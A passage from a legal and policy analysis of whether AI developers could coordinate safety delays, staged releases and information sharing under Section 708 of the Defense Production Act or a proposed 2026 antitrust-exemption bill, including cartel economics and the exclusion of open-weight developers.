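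Informal encouragement from officials would not give companies antitrust immunity. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the 1940 price-fixing case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their program to buy surplus gasoline. The Supreme Court answered that the companies had not obtained immunity in the way Congress had specified, and that tacit approval from officials who "winked at" the program was not enough. The primer on Mondaq similarly advises companies not to coordinate in reliance on Section 708 until an agreement is approved, and then to keep to its terms. This advice is more cautious than the Act requires, because the Act also protects talks to develop an agreement initiated by the President.

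The active supervision requirement may be the most dangerous for developers, because they must prove that supervision occurred, which the government controls. Courts already use the phrase when companies claim an antitrust defense for conduct that a state has authorized. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), insurers had jointly set rates that state officials could reject but often did not seriously examine. The Supreme Court held that the possibility of supervision was not enough. A judge could reach the same conclusion if the official in charge of an AI agreement only received notice of each delay. Developers should want the official to review each restriction and record the reasons for allowing it.

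The exception for developers that acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws is harder to interpret. It most plausibly means using the agreement as a cover for suppressing competition. It cannot mean merely intending to limit output, because every participant in a joint slowdown intends that, and the defense would then protect none of them. An email about needing six more months to catch up with a rival would be damaging evidence against a company that had voted to prolong a safety delay.

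### A staged release and a joint slowdown before the same judge

The best case for upholding a staged release is for the narrower version, limited to models that the government has found capable of damaging named systems. This version fits the definition's reference to critical infrastructure protection, because water and power companies would use the 60 days to repair their systems. A judge could uphold it without accepting that all AI safety is national defense or finding a large new power in a vague phrase. The official record would show which systems were at risk and how long their operators needed, and on those facts the judge should respect the officials' experience. The plaintiff's best reply is that protecting infrastructure means working on the infrastructure itself, and that the rule of narrow reading should settle any doubt. That would be a fair argument against delaying every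 model, but it is weaker when defenders are repairing vital systems during the delay.

The best case against a joint slowdown holds even if the judge agrees that AI is dangerous. Congress did not mention AI or general technological risk in the definition, and a general cap on training does not match any particular danger that Congress did mention. Even a judge who accepted the broadest reading of the definition could set aside the Attorney General's finding, because milder restraints are available. The developers' best reply, that a model may escape during training, supports only a narrower pause.

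A court would therefore probably uphold a carefully limited staged release and reject the sample slowdown. The prediction about staged release is less certain because it depends on how broadly the judge reads "protection", which no court has interpreted in this Act.

### What developers would risk if the defense failed

A lawsuit could take years, and the agreement might continue in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service, the lower courts that ruled against the tariffs paused their decisions, so the government kept collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court ruled. Every model that developers delayed during their appeal could add to their damages.

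Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month for AI services, and a jury decides that each two-month delay in releasing a model made the service worth 10 percent less to them during the delay. Each delay would then cost subscribers $40 million. Eight delays within the four years for which antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim damages would cost $320 million, or $960 million after trebling, plus the plaintiffs' legal fees. These figures are invented, and the value of an unreleased model would be difficult to prove. But a business customer with a canceled product might have a much larger loss.

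Each participant would be liable for all of the damages. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an antitrust defendant cannot make the other participants pay their share. A developer that refused to settle could therefore have to pay damages for delays to its competitors' models, which pressures everyone to settle early.

Developers who join a voluntary agreement in good faith might not be protected if a court later decides the agreement never qualified under the Act. Section 707 protects people who comply with a government order even if a court later declares the order invalid, but a voluntary agreement is not an order. When officials end an agreement, participants lose their protection only for what they do afterward. The Act does not similarly limit the effect of a court ruling, and courts normally apply their interpretation of a statute to past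 conduct. Developers would have a stronger fairness argument against criminal prosecution, because the government would be punishing them for something its own officials had approved.

Section 708 also offers no protection outside the United States, although the developers sell their models worldwide. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a joint slowdown fits that description almost exactly. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, and customers can sue for their losses in national courts. The treaty allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition, but the developers would have to prove that theirs qualified.

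US approval of an agreement would be a weak defense under European competition law. In the 1988 *Wood Pulp* case, American exporters told the European Court of Justice that US law exempted their export association from antitrust rules. The court replied that US law permitted such associations but did not require them, so the companies could have obeyed both legal systems. A voluntary agreement under Section 708 is likewise permitted but not required. Participants could avoid the conflict by releasing new models in Europe without delay, but attackers could then obtain the models there.

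## Proposals to use the Act, and the alternatives before Congress

Legal researchers suggested using Section 708 for AI safety coordination well before Amodei asked for a waiver. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill that would create a separate antitrust defense for such coordination, without requiring anyone to decide whether AI safety counts as national defense.

### Two early discussions of Section 708 and AI

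In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for laws that could help the government oversee dangerous models until Congress passed new ones. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, they suggested that Section 708 could permit safety cooperation that developers had avoided for fear of antitrust enforcement. This could include exchanges of information about dangerous capabilities, joint research, shared safety standards, and agreements to pause training or limit how fast training runs grow. They thought it could support a voluntary substitute for licensing.

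This claim is broad, and Bullock and colleagues leave out the hardest part of the argument, which is how a pause would help provide for the national defense and how the Attorney General could find that no milder agreement would be enough. They deliberately included laws whose use might face serious legal challenges, so they were not predicting that a joint pause would survive in court.

Bullock and colleagues give a fuller argument for President Biden's use of Section 705, the Act's information-gathering power, to make developers report on their models. To critics who said that the Act was about production and that AI was not an emergency, they reply that Section 705 does not require an emergency and that safety testing is as much a part of manufacturing as "injection molding or CNC machining". They add that the Commerce Department used Section 705 in 2018 to study the supply chain of the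 C-17 military aircraft, and that the study included more than ten pages on spending for physical security and cybersecurity.

The point about emergencies applies equally to Section 708. The point about manufacturing supports the shared-testing plan but gives little support to a joint slowdown. Section 705 also lets the President decide what information is necessary, whereas Section 708 requires formal findings.

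James Baker, the former military appeals judge, had discussed Section 708 three years earlier in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He wanted the government to be ready for a "breakout moment" in AI, such as another country gaining a decisive advantage. American companies might then have to work together quickly, much as makers of medical supplies did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Baker saw Section 708 as a way to mobilize the industry and did not consider using it to restrain it.

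Baker assumed that the Act applies to AI, but he expected lawsuits claiming that officials had stretched "national defense" too far. He preferred that Congress clarify the Act before a crisis. He also thought Section 708 was "so confusing and unclear as to deter its use", and saw no apparent record of its use before 2020. In fact, the government had already used it for the longstanding sealift and tanker agreements. His complaint about the drafting is more serious, because these agreements are voluntary and a company can decline to join one that its lawyers do not understand.

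### Writers who prefer other routes

Ball and Frazier, and the National Taxpayers Union, have argued that the Act is a poor basis for governing frontier models. They object mainly to compulsion, such as forced vetting or reporting, so their objections apply only partly to a voluntary agreement among companies. Felstead analyzes joint pauses under ordinary antitrust law.

An article in Just Security surveys the existing options and concludes that Congress should legislate. Its two writers work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the July bill, so they are not neutral. They argue that researchers who discover a dangerous flaw need to call their counterparts at other companies within days, but business review letters often take months, and the milder treatment of research ventures depends on formal contracts that these researchers will rarely have. They would welcome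 new guidance from the antitrust agencies, but not as a substitute for a law.

The article does not mention the Defense Production Act, but its criticism of slow procedures applies to Section 708, at least until officials have approved an agreement. After that, companies could share warnings immediately under the agreement's terms.

### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

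Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides in the House. The sponsors presented it mainly as a response to distillation by Chinese companies. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's discovery of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept the forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

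The text goes much further than distillation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of conduct from the antitrust laws:

- exchanging information or assistance about a covered AI security risk, in good faith and exclusively to deal with such risks
- coordinating or making agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, exclusively to reduce covered risks

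Companies that want to delay or limit AI must first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The text requires this notice only for delays and limits, although the sponsors' summary gives the impression that every coordinated action needs it.

The six covered risks show how differently the bill and the Defense Production Act approach the same dangers.

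| Risk in the bill | Closest part of the Act's definition of national defense | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, distillation or military use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Activities directly related to military programs | Good for models in military use, arguable for commercial ones |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons | Homeland security, emergency preparedness | Good where terrorists are the concern |
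| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Critical infrastructure protection | Good for cyberattacks |
| Loss of the ability to oversee or shut down AI | Emergency preparedness | Partial, because the plan must prepare for a disaster |
| AI that improves itself and so creates one of these risks | None | Weak unless the plan names a further harm |
| Unauthorized access to AI that creates one of these risks or benefits a listed country | Depends on the model and the harm | Varies |

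The bill is clearly better for developers who worry about loss of control or self-improving AI, which is Amodei's first concern. The Act may cover more economic damage, because its definition of critical infrastructure expressly includes systems vital to economic security, while the bill refers to "security, national public health or safety". An attack on payment systems that cost people money but endangered nobody would fit the Act better than the bill.

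All four sample plans could qualify under the bill. It would protect most of the information-sharing plan without notice, though not reports of ordinary product failures. The shared-testing plan would need a notice, because participants promise not to release a model before testing it. The staged-release plan, which Just Security gives as an example of what Congress should allow, would also need one. The joint-slowdown plan could be protected under the bill, which mentions training and development, but participants would have to state which covered risk their cap on computing power would reduce, and citing "general safety" would not be enough.

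### How the text changed between June and July

Latta first offered similar language in June as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for a delay, but it did not expressly protect an agreement resulting from those exchanges. Schiff and Banks used the same wording in an amendment to the Senate's defense bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for July 13. Ten days later they introduced the separate bill, which protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements".

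That change matters a great deal for a staged release or a slowdown, because the bill removes doubt about whether the protection covers the result of coordination. Under the amendments, developers could have argued that protecting coordination was pointless unless the result was also protected, but courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

The sponsors also reduced the antitrust agencies' power over the companies. Latta's amendment required notice to the Attorney General and the FTC. Either could end the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Schiff and Banks left the FTC out of their amendment. Their bill also dropped the power to end the exemption by determination, so the Attorney General would have to go to court to end it.

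### The two routes compared

| | Section 708 | The July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anything within the Act's definition of national defense | Six named AI risks |
| Coordinated delay | Not mentioned, so developers must argue that it qualifies | Expressly protected |
| Participants | Companies that join an agreement the government initiated | Any two or more non-federal entities, including small developers |
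| Before acting | Approval by the sponsoring official and the Attorney General | Notice to the Justice Department for a delay, nothing for information sharing |
| What developers must prove | Approval, active supervision and compliance with the agreement | Good faith and an exclusive security purpose |
| Public access | Open agreement and records, except for sensitive material | Confidential notices |
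| Duration | Five years, renewable | No expiry date |

The bill has no waiting period, so developers could begin a delay the same day they sent a notice. Making a new agreement under Section 708 takes much longer. According to Baker, President Trump invoked the Act to obtain medical equipment in April 2020, but FEMA's voluntary agreement on pandemic supplies dates from August 17. If the government needed four months in a pandemic, an AI agreement made after a dangerous discovery would probably come too late. Officials would have to approve the agreement in advance and let participants act under it when a danger appeared.

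Under the bill, two startups could begin sharing information without waiting for the government to initiate it. The bill's sponsors say companies could also work through the Frontier Model Forum or government bodies such as CAISI (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The forum alone would not be enough, because SpaceXAI is not a member.

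Section 708 requires the plaintiff to prove an unlawful purpose. The bill would instead require the developer to prove that it acted exclusively to deal with a covered risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action serving other purposes.

That could be hard for a company that gains commercially from a delay. Suppose a developer joins a 60-day staged release of cyber-capable models while it is two months behind the leader. It may want to give water companies time to repair their systems and also welcome the chance to catch up. A jury would have to decide how much the second reason mattered, probably after reading years of internal email. Under Section 708, the developer could instead rely on officials' written conclusion that the delay was necessary, provided it had followed the agreement.

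### What an express statute would settle

Unlike Section 708, the bill would not require developers to show that commercial AI falls within a definition of national defense that does not mention it, or that restraint can help provide for defense. It also would not require a presidential threat finding or a federal preparedness program. A challenge under the major questions doctrine would be much weaker, because Congress would have named both the technology and the kind of restraint.

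Courts would still have to decide what counts as a "substantial risk" or a "significant threat to the national security". The definition of a covered risk begins with "the potential for artificial intelligence" to do one of the listed things, which suggests a fairly small chance of serious harm could be enough. Developers might therefore find it easy to identify a covered risk, and a lawsuit might then be mostly about their motives.

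The bill also has a smaller version of the Defense Production Act's expiry problem. It takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lapsed in September 2025 and has since depended on stopgap extensions. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, says these extensions undermine the certainty that companies need. Courts normally treat a reference to a particular section as adopting its words, so a later lapse might not matter. Congress could avoid the question by copying the two definitions into the bill.

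### What prior approval offers

Section 708 requires the Attorney General to consider less anticompetitive alternatives before an agreement takes effect, and an official must supervise the agreement afterward. The bill has no comparable test for whether a restraint is broader than necessary. If developers proved their good faith and exclusive purpose, they could defend a six-month delay even if a one-month delay would have worked as well. The excessive length would matter only as evidence that they had another purpose.

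The Attorney General could still seek an injunction under the bill by showing that the restraint was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. This could be a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown, because the government could argue that American restraint would give China time to develop more dangerous models. But the test compares security risks with one another, so the Attorney General could not stop a delay merely because customers would lose more from it than the public would gain in safety.

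The bill's list of prohibited conduct also has a gap. The sponsors' summary presents price fixing, market allocation and boycotts as remaining illegal, but the clause prohibiting them applies only to information sharing. Developers could not defend a price agreement as a delay in release. But an agreement not to supply certain customers could be both a limit on release and a boycott, and the courts would have to decide whether the exemption covers it.

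Approval also produces a public record, although officials can limit its value. According to Baker, FEMA closed meetings under the pandemic agreement to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. AI developers would have the same reason to want closed meetings, and open ones could also reveal how to misuse a model. The public would still know that an agreement existed. The bill, by contrast, would require the Justice Department to withhold every notice of a delay, so customers might not learn that several companies had agreed to keep a model from them.

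Congress could combine both routes by letting developers start a delay by giving notice, but requiring approval to continue it beyond, say, 30 days. Developers could then respond to an urgent discovery, and officials would have time to check whether a longer restriction was justified. Without such a rule, developers could still use the bill for the first weeks of a delay while officials prepared an agreement under Section 708.

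### Status and prospects

The bill is S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House, which referred its version to the Judiciary Committee. Seven other representatives from both parties joined Latta and Whitesides as sponsors. Senator Adam Schiff's office lists Google, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the supporters, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The defense bill was the quicker route because Congress passes one every year. Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in 2026, but in the same report wrote that they had "sought" it, which suggests it did not last. The bill was still unfinished in early December, so the language could return. Otherwise the sponsors, like those of the DPA Modernization Act, will have to start again in the next Congress.

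Senate leaders were also discussing a law that would put duties on developers instead of relaxing antitrust law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block an unsafe model. Such a law would reduce the need for the shared-testing plan, because each developer would answer to the government and would not have to make promises to the others. It would also apply to companies that would never join a voluntary agreement.

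President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI because he thought existing powers were adequate. The July bill would not regulate developers, so he could sign it without contradicting himself. But Law360 reports that his administration has dismissed the companies' request for a broader exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their position from competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies have raised similar doubts about a waiver.

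That attitude is an even bigger obstacle to Section 708, which avoids the need for a new law only if the administration wants to use it. Congress could attach the bill to defense legislation that Trump wanted for other reasons, or override a veto, but it cannot make him initiate a voluntary agreement.

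## Excluded developers and cartel effects

An approved agreement could shut out developers who don't belong to it, and it could let members raise prices or slow improvement at their customers' expense. These harms need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

### How an agreement could shut out other developers

The simplest way to exclude developers from an agreement is not to invite them. The Frontier Model Forum, where six large companies already share some safety information, has no startups or smaller companies as members, according to Just Security. An official who wanted an agreement quickly might start with the Forum's members. Companies left out would miss the warnings members exchange about attacks and model flaws. They might also lack access to some products. *The "Safety" Cartel* notes that members of Project Glasswing got exclusive access to Mythos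 Preview, so a security company outside the program had to compete with rivals that had a better tool.

Costly tests can exclude developers less directly. Companies that stay out of a voluntary agreement would not have to pay for its tests. But hospitals, insurers and government buyers might refuse any model that had not passed, and Congress might later make the tests compulsory. The newsletter AI Central warns of this outcome for the White House Accord, which says its controls "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". The companies that signed it already had safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, while smaller and open-weight developers would have to add them.

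Much of the cost of an audit is the same for a large company as for a small one, as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. A startup would not need a contract that large, but even a tenth of it, $20 million a year, would take a fifth of the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics.

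Release conditions affect a different group, open-weight developers, not all of whom are small. Townhall describes Meta as the competitor most exposed to new rules, and Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it can afford any test. The difficulty for open-weight developers is technical. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, block suspicious accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. An open-weight developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the model, and those people can cheaply remove its safety training.

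The 60-day wait in the staged-release plan would not exclude these developers, since they could wait 60 days before publishing a model's weights. However, they could never satisfy a clause that required participants to monitor every user or to withdraw a model on request. The clause might be justified, because being unable to withdraw a dangerous model is a real risk, but closed developers would still have helped set a condition that their open-weight competitors could not meet. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar objection when he rejected rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", as The Indian Express reported.

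### What Section 708 requires on membership and notice

Outsiders can often watch and object to an agreement under Section 708, but they have no right to join it. The text on GovInfo requires participants to be "reasonably representative of the appropriate industry or segment of such industry". The words "or segment" weaken this requirement considerably. If officials define the segment as developers of closed frontier models, an agreement can be representative without including any startups or open-weight developers. The definition would be harder to manipulate if it were based on what models can do, regardless of how developers release them.

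Under FEMA's rules, in eCFR's *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981), the sponsoring official first sends the Attorney General a proposal that names the intended participants. If the Attorney General approves it, the official holds one or more meetings to develop the agreement, with at least seven days' notice in the Federal Register. Outsiders may therefore first hear of an agreement after the official has chosen the intended participants.

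These meetings are normally open to outsiders, and the chair decides whether to let them speak. But the official may close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, and discussions of dangerous AI capabilities would often involve both. An open-weight developer could read in the Federal Register that officials and its competitors would discuss open-weight models, but be unable to attend.

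The Department of Energy's rules for nuclear agreements, in eCFR's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), are much the same and also create no right to join. Congress was more specific about who may attend meetings for international petroleum agreements. The statute, in OpenJurist's *42 USC 6272*, requires meetings to be open, with some exceptions, to "all interested segments of the petroleum industry, consumers, and the public".

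The sponsor of an AI agreement would probably want new rules. FEMA's and the Energy Department's rules still describe voluntary agreements as a way of "expanding productive capacity and supply", although Congress removed those words from Section 708 in 2009. Participants must comply with the rules to use the antitrust defense, so a plaintiff could cite the old wording against a staged release or a slowdown. An official who replaced that wording could also add a right to join the agreement.

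Excluded developers would have some influence after an agreement took effect, because they could petition for changes to the rules. The Attorney General and the FTC must also monitor each agreement's effect on competition, study whether agreements "injure small business", and report to Congress at least once a year. Outsiders may have more leverage because participants need the antitrust defense. Participants must prove that they complied with Section 708, so an excluded rival could argue that they lost the defense because their membership was unrepresentative. The argument is untested, but the risk gives participants a reason to invite more companies.

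### What a six-month delay would achieve without the outsiders

Exclusion can also defeat the purpose of a safety agreement. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Townhall gives the same figure, and the UK AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

Suppose the participants finish a dangerous new model and agree to withhold it from the public for six months, but open-weight developers stay outside the agreement. If those developers build a comparable model without any help from the participants' model and publish it in month 4, defenders get four months to prepare instead of six. For the last two months, attackers can download the open-weight model, while ordinary customers still can't buy the participants' version, which has monitoring and other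 safeguards.

If the outsiders instead make progress only by copying the participants' public models, they cannot start until the participants release in month 6. The open-weight version then appears in month 10, delayed by the full six months. The real case is probably somewhere in between. If a share *s* of the delay passes on to the outsiders, their model appears in month 4 + 6*s*. The participants' delay protects defenders for the full six months only if *s* is at least one third.

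| Share of the delay that passes on to outsiders | Open-weight model appears, four-month lag | Open-weight model appears, seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4 | Month 7 |
| Half | Month 7 | Month 10 |
| All | Month 10 | Month 13 |

There is reason to think the share is well above zero, since American officials and companies say that Chinese developers rely on distillation. But nobody seems to have measured it, and a sponsor would need at least a rough estimate before asking for a six-month delay. The lag could also differ for biological capabilities, and it could shrink during a delay if outsiders gained the customers and staff that participants lost.

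A closed developer that refused to join would leave a larger gap. If it were one month behind the participants, the public would have a comparable model in month 1. Open-weight developers could then copy that model and publish their own version by about month 5, before the participants had released anything. How long the protection lasts therefore depends mainly on how far behind the closest outsider is.

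The joint-slowdown plan could have a worse result because it stops training as well as release. If participants made no progress for six months while outsiders four months behind continued at their usual pace, the outsiders would catch up after four months and finish two months ahead. They might well stall without new frontier models to copy. If they did not, the agreement would have given the lead to developers that do not accept joint safety conditions.

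### How a joint slowdown could be profitable

The second harm falls mainly on customers. To see how it arises, suppose four equal firms sell the same product, which costs 10 per unit to make. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, so it falls as they sell more.

Each firm chooses its output based on what it expects the others to sell. If the other three sell 18 units each, the price is 46 minus the fourth firm's own output. Its profit per unit is 36 minus its output, and its total profit is highest when it also sells 18. The four firms therefore sell 72 units at a price of 28 and make a combined profit of 1,296. If they act as one firm instead, they do best by selling 45 units at 55, which raises their combined profit to 2,025. Customers lose more than twice what the firms gain, partly because some of them no longer buy.

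| What the firms do | Units sold | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four compete | 72 | 28 | 324 |
| One firm cuts its output by 10 percent | 70.2 | 29.80 | 321 for that firm, 356 for each rival |
| All four cut their output by 10 percent | 64.8 | 35.20 | 408 |
| All four act as one | 45 | 55 | 506 |
| Three act as one against the fourth | 60 | 40 | 300 for each of the three, 900 for the fourth |

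The firms can benefit without forming a complete cartel. A joint output cut of only 10 percent raises their profits by about a quarter. They would earn the same extra profit whatever their reason for the cut, even if they honestly believed that their product was dangerous.

This makes purpose hard to judge, and Section 708 withdraws the defense from developers who acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. A plaintiff could point out that the participants earned more during the slowdown, but sincere participants would have earned more too. Karpf (2026) describes the same difficulty with Amodei's proposal in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observing that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the company asking for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

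A company's actions on its own are better evidence of its motives. In the example, a firm that cuts output by itself loses money while its rivals gain. In late November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first main stage of training its next model, called pretraining, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is otherwise hostile to him, quotes the statement. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, although losing six weeks hurts a leading company less than one that is behind. Announcing the delay might also encourage rivals to do the same.

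### Where the example fits AI poorly

The firms in the example sell identical units and decide only how many to make. AI developers sell different models and compete heavily on quality and speed. They can also keep selling their existing models during a pause, so the example doesn't show how a pause would affect prices. A pause could cost developers money if customers would have paid more for the better models being held back. The example also leaves out any harm from the product. If a delay prevented a serious cyberattack, customers could be better off despite higher prices.

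Developers could profit from moving more slowly even if prices and sales stayed the same. Suppose customers spend $1 billion a year on AI, divided equally among four developers, and each developer spends $100 million a year on a new model to avoid losing its share. Because all four do this, none gains customers, and each earns $150 million. If they agreed to release a new model only every other year, each would save an average of $50 million a year and earn $200 million, while their customers used older models. This assumes that better models do not attract new spending, which is doubtful in a growing market.

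The case for safety coordination relies on almost the same reasoning, but a race that developers cannot leave on their own may endanger the public or only cost the companies money. Developers who want an exemption therefore need evidence of the danger itself, since they could all prefer to slow down for either reason.

In August 2026, before Amodei's essay, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious", citing their near-weekly releases. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he was more worried about the markets for chips, power and construction. A joint slowdown would reduce the rapid releases he considered healthy. Developers that agree to limit training compute are also in effect agreeing to buy fewer chips, which could lower the price they pay. Chip suppliers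 might then be among the plaintiffs.

### How safety information could affect prices

Participants in any of the four plans could learn information about one another that matters for pricing. Mondaq lists model capabilities, release timing, training investment and deployment conditions among the subjects where safety cooperation comes close to unlawful coordination. For example, participants would have trouble enforcing a cap on compute without revealing some of this information.

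Sharing release plans is the most obvious problem. If a developer expects a rival to launch a better model next month, it may cut its price now to keep customers. If it knows no rival will launch anything for six months, it can keep its price high and persuade customers to sign long contracts before the new models arrive. It can do this without discussing prices with any rival.

A developer's compute plans show its rivals how many customers it can serve. Developers use similar chips to train models and to run them, so a developer that has promised to train less may have spare capacity to sell. Rivals that knew this would expect it to lower prices and could prepare. If they knew instead that it was short of chips, they could raise their own prices with little fear of losing customers to it.

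Information can also spread through ownership ties. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and will share in its revenue until 2030, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If Anthropic sent details of a training run to every forum member, they would reach Microsoft, which profits from OpenAI's success.

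Section 708's transcripts and federal observers would discourage open discussion of prices, but they would not stop a company from using what it had properly learned. The July bill would require internal controls on such use. Section 708 and FEMA's rules do not, so an agreement would need its own. For example, it could let only safety staff see the reports and keep those staff out of pricing and release decisions for some months afterward. That would be hard for a small developer, where the same few people may handle everything.

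### Ferguson's "moat-digging" criticism and the developers' replies

Ferguson connected the two harms in September when he responded to the companies' requests. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said. He also accused them of wanting "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge."

The last row of the cartel table shows why the combination worried him. When three firms cut output and the fourth does not, the fourth takes much of their business, and the three earn less than if all four had competed. A cartel with an equal rival outside it can therefore fail even if the authorities do nothing. Costly regulation makes it harder for such a rival to appear or survive, so it protects the cartel.

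David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

One of the developers' replies comes from Amodei's September essay, which called for regulation to cover every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate. This would keep domestic outsiders from undoing a delay. But Section 708 cannot provide binding rules for all companies, and such rules would not reach developers abroad. They would also strengthen Ferguson's objection by removing the American outsiders whose competition makes a cartel unprofitable.

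Amodei has also said that regulation should place fewer burdens on smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare. An exemption like that would protect most startups, but a startup that began to catch up with the leaders would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

Another reply is that officials would supervise the companies' discussions, since Amodei asked for government mediation. Townhall treats that request as an admission that the talks would otherwise be illegal, but companies planning a secret cartel would be unlikely to invite the antitrust authorities. Supervision deals with hidden collusion better than with exclusion, because officials may approve tests that outsiders cannot afford. OpenAI distanced itself from the request by saying its safety talks with rivals needed no waiver.

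Ferguson's criticism applies less to a Section 708 agreement than to the full package he described. An agreement binds only its participants, so by itself it does little to keep competitors out. That risk grows if Congress or large customers later require other developers to meet the participants' standards. Ferguson also said in August that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. If it keeps falling, new rivals will make a cartel harder to maintain, but also make a joint safety delay less useful.

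### Remedies and what each leaves unsolved

Officials could write safeguards into an agreement before approving it. These safeguards would also help the Attorney General find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The clauses below are examples.

| Remedy | Main harm | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Exclusion | Any developer that accepts these published terms may join. Fees will be proportional to revenue. |
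| Separate terms for open-weight models | Exclusion | A developer that publishes a model's weights will complete the tests beforehand. It need not monitor users or withdraw the model afterward. |
| Independent handling of data | Collusion | Participants will send release dates and compute figures only to the administering official, who will not pass them on. |
| Short duration | Both | Each restriction will end after 60 days. The administering official may extend it once and must publish the reasons. |

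Open membership cannot bring in companies that prefer to stay out, or foreign developers with which the US government would not share sensitive information. These foreign developers probably include the Chinese companies that make many open-weight models. Each new member also increases the chance of a leak. Small developers may need help to take part. Pooling computing power for safety work, one form of cooperation Felstead lists, would support them.

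Open membership can also make collusion easier. In the cartel example, three of the four firms lose money if they restrict output together, but all four gain if the fourth joins. Every important developer that joins a slowdown makes it more effective as a safety measure and more profitable as a cartel. This conflict hardly arises in information sharing, where participants remain free to build and sell what they like, so the case for open membership is strongest there.

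**Separate terms for open-weight models** would be easy to justify for most releases. They are much harder to write for a model that could help someone produce a pathogen, because testing it before publication does not make it safe afterward. Terms strict enough to prevent that danger would exclude the developer. One compromise is to let developers publish any model that is no more dangerous than those people can already download, and require them to wait only if a model is more dangerous. Open-weight developers could then match existing open models, but might never be allowed to release one with more dangerous capabilities.

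FEMA's rules already give some support to **independent handling of data**. A single participant may meet the sponsoring official to deliver or exchange information without following the usual procedures for meetings, as long as the antitrust agencies and FEMA promptly receive a copy. Each developer could therefore report separately without seeing its competitors' figures.

But the official's decisions would still reveal some information about developers' progress. If a delay applied only when two participants had comparable models, an announced delay would reveal to the first developer that a rival had caught up. The developers would also have to agree on whom to trust. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models and investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative questions its independence because it has received funding from Open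 Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. A government official would avoid that objection but would hold a collection of trade secrets that foreign intelligence services might try to steal.

Keeping delays short limits customers' losses, and the time the closest outsider needs to catch up suggests a reasonable maximum. If an outsider will publish a comparable model in four months whatever the participants do, a longer delay mostly harms the participants' customers. But some defenders need more than four months, especially those replacing industrial equipment. Officials could also approve one 60-day delay after another until the industry was releasing models on a common schedule. Because the agreement may last five years, it should limit the total days of delay in any year as well as the length of each delay.

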